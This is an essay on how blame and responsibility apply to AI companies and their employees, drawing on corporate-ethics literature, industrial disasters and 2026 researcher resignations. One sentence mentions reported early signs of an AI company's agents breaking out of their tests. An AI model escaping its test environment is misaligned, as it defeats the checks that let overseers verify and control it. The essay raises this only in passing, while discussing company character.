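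Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from future AI, which they think distracts from harms that real systems already cause. Their advice about organizations does not depend on this view, and people who fear extinction have at least as much reason to follow it. They doubt, however, that companies will do enough on their own. A company may bind itself when that serves its long-term interest, as internet firms do with outages. When caution would cost it money even in the long run, they think the pressure has to come from outside, through regulation and other consequences for ignoring known hazards.

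## Blame for the company and the position of its employees

Any penalty for ignoring known hazards has to fall on someone. If an AI company is reckless even though most of its employees are careful, blaming the company seems natural, but there are two opposite worries about where the blame should go.

One worry is that blaming a company will let individuals escape blame for their own acts. A public inquiry into Australia's banks found in 2019 that the biggest had charged fees to dead customers, forged signatures, and moved customers' money into advisers' own accounts. As Collins recounts in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, the inquiry condemned a culture of "dishonesty and greed". But individuals forged those signatures, and an adviser who did so might welcome a verdict that blames the culture.

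The other worry is that blaming individuals makes scapegoats of them and leaves the company as it was. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had changed the plane's programmed route without telling the pilots, yet the first official report mainly blamed them. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, explains that, according to later investigators, no individual had the job of telling the pilots. Airlines commonly passed on such changes informally. If Air New Zealand had just dismissed a dispatcher, the next change could have failed to reach the pilots in the same way.

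Neither worry is a reason to blame only the company or only its people, because blaming one does not reduce the blame the other deserves. Björnsson and Hess (2017) point out in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that when one person hires another to do something wrong, we often hold both responsible. The same can be true of a company and its managers. In practice, though, investigators have limited time, and a company that quickly pays a fine may hope that they will look no further.

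### Disdain, disappointment and anger

Companies often seem to deserve our anger, but when we look for something to be angry with, there seems to be nothing there. Shoemaker (2019) presents this as a puzzle about corporate blame. Baddorf approaches it through Shoemaker's earlier distinction between three kinds of moral responsibility, each tied to a different reaction. We disdain people for their character and are disappointed by their poor judgement. When they show us too little regard, we feel a kind of anger in which we want them to realize what they have done to us.

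Baddorf accepts that companies can deserve disdain and disappointment but denies that they can deserve this kind of anger. He argues that only something with a mind can be a fitting target for the anger, that having a mind requires being capable of conscious experience, and that companies are not capable of it. If they were, he adds, we would have a moral reason not to cause them pain.

| Response | Example | Does the company need to feel guilt? |
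|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "Dunmore's tests are too short" | No |
| Disdain | An engineer won't apply to Dunmore because of its character | No |
| Demand for reform | A hospital asks Dunmore to stop risky tests | No, but it must be able to change |
| Punishment | A court fines Dunmore or orders reforms | Not if the aim is deterrence or reform, but perhaps if the aim is suffering |
| Anger that seeks remorse | A victim wants Dunmore to grasp what it did to her | Disputed |

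Björnsson and Hess think that companies can meet the demand for remorse without feeling anything. They divide guilt into parts, such as believing that one is to blame, accepting the costs of putting things right, and being disposed to change, and ask which parts a moral agent needs. In their version of the ACME case, a competitor accuses the company of polluting the river. ACME investigates, and its board adopts the position that ACME is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line and starts dealing with the pollution, which is expensive, and its employees gradually become more careful. ACME may do this because it holds that one should make amends for harm, even when its image does not require it. No employee has to feel guilty, or even agree that ACME did anything wrong.

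One objection is that guilt ought to hurt. Björnsson and Hess answer that when a company tries to change its values, the effort conflicts with its old habits, and this conflict is disruptive and unwelcome, much as pain is. This answer is less convincing than the rest of their account, because a change of accounting software is also disruptive and unwelcome, and few victims would be satisfied to hear that a company had gone through that kind of disruption.

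Collins argues that members are physical parts of an organization, as an engine is part of a motorcycle, and that the organization literally feels guilt when its members feel guilty as members. This would explain how a company can feel guilt, but it raises the question of how many members must feel it. A company could also feel guilty in this sense without reforming. Dunmore's engineers might feel terrible about the last launch while preparing the next one on the same schedule. Someone harmed by the last launch would have good reason to prefer ACME, which reforms without feeling guilt.

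This dispute matters less than one might expect. Baddorf suspects that disdain and disappointment can serve most of the moral purposes people want anger to serve, and that legal and social sanctions can apply even if a company can't deserve anger. Courts could still order the kind of reform that Diamantis proposes. Björnsson and Hess add that public anger can make sense even towards a company that cannot yet respond with anything like guilt, because the pressure may lead it to hire people and write policies that make such a response possible. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within days of a public outcry, so pressure can change what an AI company does, whether or not the company feels anything like guilt.

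A penalty on a company also burdens its members. Collins argues that they should share this burden in proportion to how far each was implicated in the wrong. Suppose Dunmore owed a hospital $6 million and Dunmore's 600 employees had to pay it. An equal split would cost each of them $10,000, including a tester who had objected in writing. Collins would have the people who pushed the launch through pay most of the $6 million. A real fine falls mainly on shareholders, so it follows her principle only loosely.

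### Deepwater Horizon

Shoemaker introduces his puzzle with the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured into the sea for 87 days. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other. BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter. In 2014 a judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well.

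One proposal is to ask whether BP was a responsible company before asking whether it was responsible for the explosion. A responsible company, like a responsible babysitter, takes its duties seriously, thinks about what could go wrong, and learns from its mistakes.

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel reported in 2007 that BP had wrongly treated a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work through injury. The panel had studied only BP's American refineries, so the people in charge of drilling may never have taken in its findings, but a responsible company would have made sure that they did.

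Asking about BP's character first makes scapegoating less likely. An inquiry into the explosion alone leads quickly to the two supervisors, because they had accepted a mistaken explanation of a pressure test that evening. Asking whether BP was responsible in the babysitter's sense leads instead to the senior managers who could have spread the lessons of Texas City.

People can also ask about an AI company's character before any disaster, for example by looking at what OpenAI did with the early signs that its agents were breaking out of their tests. But the answer can't replace finding out who caused a particular harm. A responsible company may cause an accident through bad luck, and an irresponsible one may have played no part in the accident being investigated. A fisherman who lost his income to the BP oil spill needed a court to decide who caused it, whatever the court thought of BP's character.

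### Passengers and stowaways

Fricker builds collective vice out of members' joint commitments, so on her account an employee's share of the blame depends on whether they joined in. She distinguishes passengers, who go along with a commitment they don't share, from stowaways, who work alongside the others without going along. *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* illustrates this with a workplace where racist jokes and nicknames are common. Many white employees at least go along with them and ostracize anyone who won't. A stowaway there has no part in the collective blame. Fricker thinks being a stowaway is sometimes the best a decent person can do, and that it can take courage.

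She gives more credit for a collective virtue to members who bring the good motive themselves than to passengers who follow them. Presumably, members who bring a bad motive likewise deserve more blame than those who follow.

Suppose Dunmore's employees had jointly committed to beating their rivals whatever the risk. An engineer who thinks this is mad but meets every deadline is a passenger. A tester who takes as long as each test needs, and signs only the approvals she believes, is a stowaway. Fricker says that, strictly speaking, a group with a stowaway does not have the trait as a whole, and only the members who share the commitment do. On this view, Dunmore as a whole would no longer be reckless if it hired one such tester. This does little to protect the company in practice, because the other employees would still form a reckless group that ran nearly everything.

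In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins is less forgiving of people who keep quiet, arguing that members share authorship of an organization's wrong and have an excuse only if they use their role to signal that they disavow it. The tester's refusal to sign would probably count as a signal if anybody noticed it, but complaining to friends at the weekend would not. This standard seems fair to senior staff, who can usually object without losing much, but it is harsh on a junior engineer whose right to live in the country depends on the job.

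### Leaving and staying in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he made a different charge against each company. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. The first charge is close to carelessness, and the second is closer to recklessness because it concerns people who see the danger and go ahead.

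Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of this while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity, which protects his employer, but on Collins's view it may also weaken his excuse because he was not using his role.

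On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. He said he was not judging those who stay, and conceded that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

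Bengio has a stake in the matter because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and his letter invites people to join such efforts. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. The people who stay also have a stake, since many of them own shares in their employer.

Hubinger has not fully defended staying, but his public remarks suggest part of a defence. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. If he is right, people inside the company still have time to prepare for the models that worry him. Some safety work is also very hard to do elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, which no outsider could do in the same way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that he showed the announcement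 to the company's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

Another argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. The strength of this argument depends on the job's other effects. Suppose a safety researcher prevents one in 50 of the serious incidents that her replacement would have let through, but her work also makes launches smoother, so the company launches 3% more often. Serious incidents would then rise by about 1%, because 0.98 times 1.03 is 1.009. If she prevented one in 20 instead, incidents would fall by about 2%. Bengio and the people who stay seem to disagree largely about numbers like these, which nobody has measured.

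The belief that one's own company is the most responsible is easier to test. Bengio says each American company believes it must win because only it would use the technology morally, and they can't all be right. Anthropic's staff have the best case, since their company scored highest in both recent comparisons of AI companies' safety practices. But having the most careful company in a race does not make the race safe, and a careful company that speeds up its rivals may do more harm than good.

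Coxon told Time magazine that many of his former colleagues are more resigned than confident. In the interview, which Bengio quotes, he described people who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. These people resemble Fricker's passengers, although some of them may slow things down in ways outsiders can't see.

Staff who stay can also object together. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to the letter. This is some evidence that employees can influence what their companies do. On 28 August, however, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

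Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the outside evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. But an outside evaluator needs people inside the companies who will talk to it frankly, so METR's job would be harder if every safety-minded employee followed Benton there.

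### The company they leave behind

On the summative account, which counts how many members have a trait, a company becomes less cautious almost by definition when cautious people leave. If 40 of its 100 researchers are cautious and 20 of those leave, the cautious share falls from 40% to 25%. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the members most likely to complain. He also described officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. They became its official dissenters, and their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them. A company can likewise lose the benefit of its employees' caution even if none of the cautious ones leave.

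The role-bearer view concerns what people are disposed to do at work, so when someone leaves, it matters who takes over the job. A safety researcher's departure makes a large difference if she regularly delayed launches and her successor is less willing to, but little difference if she approved every launch despite her private despair.

On Fricker's account, the departure of a committed minority is especially serious. If a few people care about safety and the rest follow their lead, a company that loses those few has only passengers left. Its caution can survive if good procedures keep the passengers on course, as they do on her appointments committee. At a young company where the procedures depend on particular people, the commitment may fade within a few launches. When stowaways leave a reckless company, by contrast, its commitment to haste remains as strong as before, but fewer people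 resist it.

If the vice lies in structure and procedures, most departures change very little. If Dunmore's head of testing resigns in protest and her successor still reports to the head of product, bad news will reach the directors no more easily than before. Her resignation would help only if it led someone to change the reporting line. That is more likely if many people leave at once, because gradual departures give a company time to hire replacements. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave.

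A resignation can still affect a company's unwritten norms. Dunmore's employees keep quiet because each thinks the others expect it. If one of them resigns and says publicly why, the rest learn that at least one colleague shared their doubts, and a few may voice their own, as Hubinger and Marks did after Coxon left. But the remaining employees might also conclude that people with doubts are supposed to leave, and then anyone who stays will seem to agree with the launches.
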